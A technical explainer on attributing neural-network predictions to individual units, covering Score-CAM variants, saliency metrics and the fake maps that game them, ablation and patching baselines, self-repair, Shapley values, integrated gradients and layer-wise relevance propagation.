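Average increase is the percentage of images for which *O*ᵢ is greater than *Y*ᵢ. For example, if masking lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 for one image and raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 for another, the drops are 25 percent and zero. The average drop is 12.5 percent and the average increase is 50 percent. A good heat map should have a low average drop and a high average increase.

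With VGG16 on 2,000 ImageNet images, Score-CAM had an average drop of 31.5 percent, against 47.8 percent for Grad-CAM, and an average increase of 30.6 percent, against 19.6 percent. The differences are large, but the comparison favours Score-CAM because both measures mask the image and check the score, which is also how Score-CAM chooses its weights.

### Testing a region and testing a unit

Score-CAM's most serious problem for ranking units is that it tests the part of the image where a unit fires without changing the unit itself. Suppose two channels have identical activation maps that cover a dog's head, each with a pooled activation of 2. The final layer gives the first channel a weight of 3 for "dog" and the second a weight of 0, so they contribute 6 and 0 to the logit. Score-CAM still gives both channels the same weight, because identical maps produce identical masks, masked images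 and scores.

A channel that lowers the score can also get a high weight. In the gardening example, the table unit contributed −1.2 to the gardening logit. But if it fires on a patch of ground with plants on it, its mask leaves the plants visible, and the masked image may well score high for gardening. That score determines the table unit's weight, even though it reflects every unit that responds to what is left of the image.

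The unit may not be active in the masked image from which its weight is computed. In a deep layer, a unit's activation at one position depends on a patch of the image much larger than the area that position covers in the mask, so the mask can remove surroundings that the activation depended on.

In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) leave the image unchanged and test the activation maps inside the network. They treat each map as either present, with its original values, or absent, with every value set to zero. In the example of the dog's head, removing the first map would lower the score by 6 points, and removing the second would not lower it at all. Ablation-CAM, a close relative of Score-CAM, also removes the maps themselves.

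Masking the image is still a sensible way to find out whether the region where a channel fires is enough for the network to recognise the class. However, even the resulting heat map can point to the wrong places. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked this with their classifier that could not see the bottom of the image. They made two sets of 100 test images, each image showing two animals of the same class, with one of them in the unseen strip. They then measured how much of each heat map lay in that strip, as a share of the map's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values):

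| Method | Spliced photographs | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

A completely even map would score about 49 percent. Score-CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM, but the results varied so much between images that the difference means little. A channel that detects fur, for instance, responds to both animals. The visible animal gives the channel a high weight, which also brightens the heat map over the unseen one. Ablation-CAM has the same problem even though it removes the channel.

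### Masked images and weak maps

A masked image is unlike the network's training images. The hidden parts fade to black, or to the dataset's average colour if the software applies the mask after normalising the image, and the visible parts have soft, unnatural edges. A fall in the score may mean that the mask hid something important, or only that the network handles such images badly. If a channel responds to a small detail, such as a dog's nose, its masked image may be nearly blank and get a score that has little to do with that detail.

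The rescaling in the second step also discards how active a channel was. Score-CAM stretches every map to run from 0 to 1, so a map that peaks at 0.01 can produce the same mask as one that peaks at 10. This does limited harm to the heat map, since the final sum uses the original activations and the weak map adds very little. But if someone ranks channels by their weights, a barely active channel can rank first.

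Rescaling can also hide positions where a channel is strongly active. If a channel's activations are 9, 9.5 and 10 at three positions, the mask values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the mask blacks out the first position despite its high activation. A map with the same value everywhere can't be rescaled, since its maximum and minimum are equal. InterpretDL leaves such maps unchanged.

### What later variants change

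Most variants make the heat maps smoother or faster to compute. *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) runs each channel's test many times with random noise added to either the mask or the masked image, and averages the scores. When ten people without a technical background chose among six heat maps for each of 250 images, they picked one of the two SS-CAM versions 20.6 percent of the time, Score-CAM 14.9 percent and Grad-CAM 9.8 percent. These preferences are only weak evidence of the maps' faithfulness to the network.

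Smoothing multiplies the number of model runs. TorchCAM repeats each test 35 times by default, which comes to 17,920 runs for one image on VGG16. Its default noise has a standard deviation of 2, while mask values only range from 0 to 1, so each masked image consists largely of noise. TorchCAM also includes IS-CAM, which applies each mask at several strengths and averages the scores.

Other variants need fewer runs. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 methods papers, including those on Cluster-CAM and ReciproCAM. Cluster-CAM groups similar maps. ReciproCAM masks positions in the layer's activation maps instead of the image, so on a 7-by-7 grid it needs 49 runs however many channels there are. But it scores positions and not channels, so it can't be used to rank units.

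Opti-CAM adjusts the channel weights separately for each image to maximise the masked image's logit. This extends Score-CAM's idea by directly optimising something close to what average drop measures. In Taimeskhanov's test, however, about a third of the norm of Opti-CAM's map was in the strip that the network couldn't see, a larger share than for Grad-CAM or Score-CAM. The researchers had tuned Opti-CAM to have a low average drop, so a low average drop evidently doesn't guarantee a faithful map.

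### A meaningless map that scores well

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed the weakness of these measures with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. Its heat map is 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, which is 0. The map is the same for every image and class, so it explains nothing, but masking an image with it removes only one pixel and hardly changes the network's output.

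On VGG16 and all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15 percent, compared with 26.13 percent for Score-CAM and 66.42 percent for Grad-CAM. Its average increase was 45.51 percent, compared with 24.75 percent for Score-CAM, the best of the real methods. Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks in the study and the highest average increase on four of them. Because average increase counts any rise in probability, however small, it should be near 50 percent if removing a pixel nudges the probability up about as often as down.

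Jung and Oh proposed a measure of the opposite effect, called average drop in deletion, which hides the highlighted region and rewards a large fall in probability. Fake-CAM should do very well on this too, because hiding everything it highlights leaves only one pixel visible.

The results also depend heavily on the details of the test. Three studies measured average drop on VGG16 with ImageNet images:

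| Study | Images | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM's developers | 2,000 | 47.8% | 31.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, for SS-CAM | 2,000 | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Poppi and colleagues | 50,000 | 66.4% | 26.1% |

In the SS-CAM study, every method had an average drop of about 90 percent, and Score-CAM no longer had an advantage over Grad-CAM. Average drops from different papers are therefore not comparable, because the papers do not share a protocol. Eshghi and colleagues found the same problem across the field.

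### ADCC and how to game it

Poppi and colleagues proposed to replace the two measures with a single score, ADCC, that combines average drop with two other quantities. Coherency is the correlation between the heat map and a second heat map, which the same method makes from the masked image. It is high if the method highlights the same things again. Complexity is the average value of the heat map, so a map that highlights everything has a complexity of 1. With all three expressed as fractions, ADCC is their harmonic mean, after subtracting complexity and average drop from 1:

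ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever one of its parts is close to zero. Fake-CAM has nearly the highest possible complexity, so its ADCC is 0.01 percent. On VGG16, Score-CAM had a coherency of 0.938, a complexity of 0.203 and an average drop of 0.261, which gives an ADCC of about 0.82, compared with 0.54 for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM had the highest ADCC on four of the six networks and Grad-CAM on the other two.

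In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) showed that a slightly different fake, HalfCAM, can score well on ADCC. Its map is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Masking an image with it dims the whole image by half, which usually has little effect on a classifier's output. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because it produces the same map every time. If the average drop were 10 percent, its ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73. That is close to the 0.74 that Poppi and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM++, a real method, on ResNet-18. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

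### ARCC

Domeniconi and colleagues proposed ARCC, which keeps coherency and complexity but replaces average drop with an existing measure called ROAD (Remove And Debias). ROAD removes 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the pixels, once starting with the highest-ranked pixels in the heat map and once starting with the lowest-ranked. It fills the gaps by blending in the surrounding colours, so the altered image looks less artificial than one with blacked-out pixels. The score is the average difference in class probability between the two orders. If the map is faithful, removing the highest-ranked pixels first should lower the probability much more, which gives a high score.

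HalfCAM fails this test because nearly all its pixels are tied, so the order of removal is arbitrary and the two probabilities are about the same. The resulting ROAD score is near zero, which lowers the harmonic mean. ARCC also responds to how widely a map spreads its highlighting, which ROAD alone does not measure. Raising every value in one heat map to the power of 1/8 spread the highlighting over much more of the image without changing the order of the pixels. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

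To test which measure best reflects a heat map's accuracy, the researchers made images for which they knew what the network used. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class, and the networks classified about 99 percent of the images correctly. The researchers ran ten attribution methods on four networks and compared each heat map with the true position of the shape. ARCC scores correlated best with the results of this comparison. On FunnyBirds, an existing set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average drop correlated worst on both datasets.

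This is good evidence against average drop, though the true answer in the shapes test is partly assumed. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a heat map that correctly showed only that corner would score lower. The researchers also acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes. ARCC still penalises complexity, so it would lower the score of an accurate heat map for a network that uses the whole image.

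Score-CAM does worse under ARCC than under average drop. In a comparison of five CAM methods on ordinary photographs, it came first on only one of the four networks. But that comparison used early layers, where Score-CAM's masks follow edges and textures, so the result doesn't contradict its better performance at the last layer in Poppi's study.

None of these measures can check a ranking of units, because they all evaluate only the finished heat map. If two channels have the same map *A*, they add (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*A* to the heat map, so moving all the weight from one to the other doesn't change any pixel. A heat map could therefore get a perfect ARCC even if all of that weight were on a channel that has no effect on the network's prediction.

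## Removing or replacing the unit itself

The most direct way to find out what a unit did is to take it away. In ablation, the analyst runs the network on the input and records the target, then sets one unit to a baseline value, runs the later layers again and records the target a second time. The unit's score is the difference:

Δₙ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*; *a*ₙ ← *b*)

Here *s* is the target, *x* is the input, *a*ₙ is the activation of unit *n* and *b* is the baseline. A positive score means the unit raised the target. When the baseline is the unit's value on another input, researchers usually call the procedure activation patching.

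In a final linear layer, removing a unit gives the same score as multiplying its activation by its weight. In earlier layers, it avoids the errors in gradient-based scores. In the two small cases described above, multiplying the gradient by the activation gave scores of 0 and 3, but removing the unit lowers the output by 1 in both, which is the correct score.

The drawback is that every unit needs its own run of the network, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Ranking all the feed-forward neurons of Gemma-2-2B on one prompt would take 239,616 runs, and more if the analyst scores each token separately. Analysts often compromise by estimating the scores with gradients and ablating only the top candidates.

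### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, applied ablation to the channels of image classifiers. For each channel *k*, the method sets the whole activation map to zero, reruns the later layers and records the new class score *s*ₖ. The channel's weight is the fraction of the score that disappeared:

*w*ₖ = (*s* − *s*ₖ) / *s*

The method then combines the maps into a heat map as Grad-CAM does. Its weights can be negative, unlike Score-CAM's. In the gardening example, removing the table unit raises the logit from 2.5 to 3.7, so that unit gets a weight of −0.48, while the plant unit gets 0.72.

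Ablation-CAM's weights are better for ranking channels than the brightness of the heat map, because the weights already reflect the activations and the heat map multiplies by them again. Suppose two channels each contribute 2 points to a logit, one with an activation of 1 and a final-layer weight of 2, the other with an activation of 2 and a final-layer weight of 1. Ablation-CAM weights them equally, but the second adds twice as much to the heat map. Ablation-CAM also divides by the class logit *s*, which reverses every sign if *s* is negative, so the plain drop in the logit, *s* − *s*ₖ, is safer for ranking.

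### Choosing a baseline

Each of the common baselines answers a slightly different question:

| Baseline | What would the target be if the unit... | How it can create an unrealistic state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | were silent? | The unit may never be zero on real inputs |
| Average over a dataset | had its typical value? | A unit that is always 0 or 10 never takes the value 5 |
| Value on a random input | had a value unrelated to this input? | The value may conflict with those of other units |
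| Value on a matched input | responded to an input with one detail changed? | The combination of values may still be new |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. An ablation score includes both effects, although only deletion shows how much the model needed the unit.

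Zero is often the least realistic replacement value. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) notes that zeroing one attention head gave it values it never takes on real inputs. The researchers therefore also replaced the head's output with its output for another galaxy with nearly the same redshift. On average, this shifted the model's predictions by only 0.0009 in one direction and 0.0004 in the other, while predictions for the paired galaxies typically differed by about 0.035. As a check, they patched 320 galaxies with their own outputs, and the predictions stayed exactly the same.

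In language models, zeroing a component also tends to shrink the residual stream. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for an attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. Replacing the head's output with zero lowered the divisor on 100 percent of these tokens, compared with 98.75 percent for an average output and 90.66 percent for an output from random text. For another head in the last attention layer, zeroing could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

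*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes a model too far from activations that could really occur. Replacing them with values from real inputs can also do this. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a two-unit example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the pair of activations on real inputs of some class always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Taking the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that swapping single units will eventually produce such states for nearly any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

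An unrealistic state does no harm if later layers don't respond to the direction in which it is unusual, because the deviation then doesn't affect the output. But the new state may activate a pathway that is dormant on real inputs. The output may then change as the analyst expected, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how often this happens.

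To minimize the damage from replacing a component, Li and Janson search for the constant that keeps the model's predictions over a whole dataset as close as possible to the originals. Another constant or a random value would delete the same information, so any extra damage it does must come from spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small with indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". For the median component, the optimal constant had only 11 percent of the effect of zeroing, 18 percent of the effect of random values and 33 percent of the effect of the average. Most of what the usual baselines measured was therefore spoofing. The optimal constant also produced the ranking closest to the one from matched inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.83 for the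 average and 0.59 for zero.

However, the method doesn't work directly on a single prediction, because the constant that best preserves the output on one input is the unit's own activation, which would give every unit a score of zero. The analyst has to fit the constant on many inputs before applying it to the one in question, so it is guaranteed to do the least damage only on average.

Matched inputs keep most of the context consistent, which reduces spoofing. But they are hard to construct for many tasks, and Li and Janson point out that the replacement can still carry useful information about the original input.

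### The same baseline can be a different dose

A paper from October 2026 shows that even a fixed baseline does not treat all inputs alike. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked language models whether statements were true or false and paired each true statement with a false one that had the same wording except for one fact. If a unit's activation is *a* on the original statement and *a*′ on its partner, with midpoint *m*, then setting the unit to *v* gives a dose of

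λ = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose that the unit's average over the dataset is 3. For two invented pairs of statements, the doses are:

| | *a* | *a*′ | Dose from zero | Dose from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pair 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | −8 | −2 |

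In these cases, zeroing the unit reverses its signal instead of just removing it, and for the second pair the reversed signal is eight times as strong as the original. Using the average instead also overshoots, but by less. Scores from a single baseline are therefore hard to compare between inputs, or between units on the same input.

An analyst who has a matched input can give units the same dose by setting each one to its value on that input, or to the midpoint between its two values. This only works for units whose values differ between the two inputs. For the rest, the difference *a* − *a*′ is zero, so the dose is undefined.

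Another approach is to train the model on inputs with missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which was trained to fill in tokens hidden behind a special mask. The mask is a realistic baseline for this model because it appeared often in training. But it stands for a missing input token, so it doesn't provide a baseline for internal units.

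Because a unit can be replaced in many ways, a score means little unless the analyst reports which method was used. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often omit the replacement method, the metric, and the inputs that supply the replacement values.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used ablation to find which units a classifier needs for each class. Their network was a VGG16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to zero in turn, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others. Half of the test photographs belonged to the class, so guessing would score 50 percent.

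For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and then removed groups of them on new ones:

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

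Zeroing 20 units nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that removing the units had not simply broken the network. The same 20 units were also almost enough by themselves to recognise ski resorts. The pattern held across all 365 classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

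This ranks units for a class, not for one image. To explain the prediction for a single photograph, the analyst would have to remove each unit and record the change in that photograph's ski resort score. The score is a better measure than accuracy here because removing a unit can lower the score considerably without changing the predicted class.

### When single removals mislead

Suppose that two units, A and B, both have an activation of 1 and that the baseline is zero. The output is either the larger of the two activations or the smaller:

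| | Output is the larger | Output is the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Both units present | 1 | 1 |
| A removed | 1 | 0 |
| B removed | 1 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two units each have an activation of 1, and removing a unit sets its activation to zero. If the output is the larger activation, removing either unit changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to zero. A classifier with two separate dog detectors could behave like this, and a display based on single removals would leave out both detectors. If the output is the smaller activation, removing either unit reduces the output to zero, so both get a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

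Starting with both units absent and restoring one at a time gives the opposite result. Either unit brings back the whole output in the first case and none of it in the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses logic gates to show that removal finds units that are needed together, while restoration finds units that can each produce the output alone. Running both tests is better when time and compute allow.

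Removing a unit can also give a different result from swapping in its value from another input. Suppose a model answers "no" because two units contribute −0.5 each, for a total of −1. Removing one leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no". But if that unit contributes +1 on another input, swapping in that value gives +0.5 and flips the answer to "yes". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some cases every single swap flips a decision but no single removal does. In those cases, whether every unit or no unit appears decisive depends on which test is run.

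*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patching score for one component always mixes its own effect with interaction effects, which depend on the states of other components. It proves that the interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement values and are negligible when the model is nearly linear between them. This is another reason to take the replacement value from a matched input instead of using zero. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that patching one component at a time generally can't show whether its effect would be the same if another component changed, so testing this requires changing both.

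### Shapley values

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, accounts for interactions between units by averaging over them. The calculation starts with all units at their baselines, restores them one at a time, and records how much each restoration changes the output. A unit's Shapley value is the average change from restoring it, over all possible orders.

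Two units can be added in two orders. If the output is the larger activation, the first unit raises it from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. If the output is the smaller activation, the first unit adds nothing and the second raises it from 0 to 1. Each unit therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both cases, and the two values add up to the output, as Shapley values should.

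For a set *N* of *n* units, the general formula is

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the other units. *V*(*S*) is the target when only the units in *S* are present, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of subsets of that size. Shapley values add up to the difference between the target with all units present and with none. Units that never change the target get zero, and interchangeable units get equal values. The values are additive, so a unit's value for the average logit over a set of images is the average of its values for the individual images.

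But in this example, the averaging gives the same scores to two units that can replace each other as to two units that work only together, although the two cases call for very different explanations. Showing the single-removal score next to the Shapley value would distinguish them, because the single-removal score is 0 for each interchangeable unit and 1 for each unit that works only with the other.

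The cost is prohibitive for all but the smallest sets. There are 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 units and a number with 155 digits for the 512 channels of VGG16's last convolutional layer. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the calculation feasible for large image classifiers with three shortcuts:

- They sampled random orders instead of going through all of them. The average over a sample is an unbiased estimate of the true value.
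- They removed units from the full network in each sampled order and stopped once performance fell below a threshold. Beyond that point the network is effectively dead, so they counted the remaining units' contributions as zero.
- They kept a range of uncertainty for each unit and continued sampling only those units that might or might not belong in the top 100.

On SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 channels, the third shortcut cut the number of samples by a factor of about ten. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from ordinary sampling. Early stopping saved nearly another factor of ten.

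The researchers then scored all 17,216 channels of a larger classifier, Inception-v3, using each channel's average output as the baseline. Removing the 10 channels with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. The target was accuracy over many images, so these scores also rank channels for the network as a whole. The method would work for one prediction if the target were the logit, but the analyst would have to repeat the sampling for every image.

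Shapley values also make the problem of unrealistic states worse. A single removal takes out one unit, but when units are added in random order, about half of them are missing, on average, when a given unit is added. The Shapley value therefore includes the unit's effect in many damaged networks that bear little resemblance to the one that made the prediction. Early stopping helps somewhat, because it skips the networks with the most units missing.

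### Later layers that compensate

Redundancy turned out to be common in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then compared the fall in the top token's logit with the layer's direct effect, as measured by direct logit attribution. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, although removal should lower it by at least that much because it also disrupts the later layers that use the missing output.

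When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally pull down the logit of the top token, pulled it down less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The researchers called the increase in the later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

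Removing a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads, using ordinary text instead of prompts about facts. They still found compensation, now usually called self-repair, in several families of models. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. Perhaps 30 percent of self-repair came from the change in normalization. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the logit even rose above its original value. An analyst therefore can't correct the score for one prediction with an average rate of repair.

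Self-repair can change how units rank. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 0.5 and another 0.3, and that later layers compensate for 0.3 of the first head's effect when it is removed but for none of the second's. Removal then gives scores of 0.2 and 0.3, so the second head ranks first. Both rankings are accurate, but the direct effect measures what each head added to the logit in the original run, while removal measures how much the logit falls after later layers have compensated. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acted or the ones that would have taken over. For explaining a prediction already made, the component that acted seems the better answer. A large gap between the two scores is worth showing to the reader because it indicates that other units can compensate.

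The units that take over may not appear in the ranking. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) again uses GPT-2 Small and sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Three heads do most of the copying of the right name, which the model prefers by an average of 2.57 logits. Removing all three changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

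Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal score as an irrelevant unit, so no method that relies only on these measurements can tell them apart. They instead score every other head twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranked a backup above an ordinary head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for single removals and 50 percent for guessing. The method works only if the analyst already knows which heads to remove first. With other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent.

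Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this is not repair at all. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons carried more than half of the model's total effect on the verdict. They changed the dose of these core neurons gradually and measured the contribution of units in later layers, which followed a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the later unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the coupling. Take a unit with an "own" value of 0 and a γ of −0.5. In the intact model, where the dose λ is 1, it lowers the margin by 0.5. At a dose of 0 it contributes nothing, which looks like a repair of 0.5, and at a dose of −1 it raises the margin by 0.5, which looks like a repair of 1. The unit already opposed the core neurons in the intact model, and its effect weakened and then reversed along with their signal, so it did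 not switch on to compensate. This could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, since the usual baselines give every prompt a different dose.

Of 81 later units in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the core neurons. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at other doses with a typical error of 9 percent of the unit's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads fit the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. This suggests that at least some of the known backups are not dormant, so an analyst could detect them without removing anything.

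The evidence is still narrow. The main experiments covered one task, and the researchers chose units whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ for other tasks and units. They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, far less than the 30 percent Rushing and Nanda reported, so the mix of causes probably depends on the task and the model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers a way to measure that mix by splitting the repair after each removal into three parts: weaker suppression by heads that normally oppose the answer, the net response of all other components, and the change in normalization.

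## Passing relevance backwards through the network

A backward pass can score every unit at once, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each unit. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights. The pass starts at the target and works back through the layers, finding the gradient of the target with respect to every activation. It takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary run.

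### Gradient times activation

The simplest score is a unit's activation multiplied by its gradient. HiResCAM multiplies the same two numbers at each position of an image. If the baseline isn't zero, the difference from the baseline replaces the activation. In language models the baseline is often the unit's value *a*′ on a contrasting input, and researchers call the result attribution patching, because it estimates what activation patching would measure:

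score = (*a* − *a*′) × ∂*s*/∂*a*

Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the logit difference between "are" and "is" has a gradient of 0.3 with respect to that activation. The unit's score is (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.2, so swapping in the value from "The parent" should lower the logit difference by about 1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit in the model at every token.

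The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant from *a* to *a*′. It therefore fails in the saturated case described earlier, where the output rises with a unit's value up to 1 and then stays flat. With the unit at 2, the score is zero, although removing the unit lowers the output by 1. Taking the gradient at the baseline instead gives a score of 2, twice the true effect, because the gradient there is 1.

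### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline *b* to the actual value:

score = (*a* − *b*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*s*/∂*a* d*t*, with the gradient taken at *b* + *t*(*a* − *b*)

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the true effect of 1. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the score is 0.8, and with 25 it is 0.96. Each point needs its own backward pass, but the number of points doesn't depend on the number of units.

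When there are several units, they all move from their baselines together, and their scores add up to the total change in the output. This can hide a backup. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, 2 and 1, and both baselines are zero:

| Method | Score of the unit at 2 | Score of the unit at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the unit | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 |

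The first unit is larger at every point on the line, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to it. But without the first unit, the second would still keep the output at 1.

For units inside the network, the analyst also has to decide what to move. Moving a layer's activations in a straight line is simple, but the values halfway along may not occur on any real input. Conductance moves the network's input instead, from a baseline input to the actual one, and lets the hidden units follow. At each step it multiplies the gradient with respect to a hidden unit *h* by the change in *h* during that step, then adds up the results:

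conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂*s*/∂*h*) (d*h*/d*t*) d*t*

Suppose the input *x* goes from 0 to 2, the hidden unit computes *x*², and the output follows the hidden unit up to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden unit is 1 until *x* reaches 1, and 0 afterwards. The hidden unit rises from 0 to 1 while the gradient is 1, so its conductance is 1, which equals the total change in the output. A common shortcut averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the unit's total change in activation, which here gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. Arora and colleagues use this shortcut in their formula for language models in *Matryoshka Attribution*, so the resulting scores need not add up to the change in the output.

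Using a whole input as the baseline also keeps the layers consistent with each other, while using each unit's average does not. If a unit is 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the rest, its average is 1. A later unit that computes max(0, *x* − 1), where *x* is the first unit's value, has an average of 0.5, but its value is 0 when the first unit is at its average. Scores relative to these two averages will therefore be inconsistent from one layer to the next.

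### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, sends back shares of the target's value instead of gradients. All of that value starts at the output as relevance. Each unit *j* then divides its relevance among the units *i* that feed it, in proportion to how much each one contributed to its weighted sum:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *R*ⱼ

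Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the activation of unit *i* times the weight that connects it to unit *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of these products. A unit's relevance is the total of the shares it receives. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, they receive 4 and 2. No relevance is lost in the division, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the target's value.

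LRP ignores nonlinear functions on the way back and passes all of the output's relevance to the weighted sum before the function. This solves the saturation problem, because an output that has levelled off at 1 still passes a relevance of 1 to the unit behind it. The result also depends on how the rule treats biases. In the earlier case of max(0, *x* − 2) with *x* at 3, the unit gets a relevance of 3 if the bias receives a share as though it were an input, because the contributions are then 3 and −2. If the rule leaves the bias out, the unit gets 1, which is how much the output would fall if the unit were removed.

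The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 6 splits into 600 and −594. Raising the first contribution to 10.1 would roughly halve both scores, to 303 and −297. Most software therefore adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.5, the scores are 100 and −99, which add up to only 1, so most of the relevance is lost. Other versions of the rule give more weight to positive contributions, which also steadies the scores but plays down evidence against the class. An LRP score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the analyst used in each layer.

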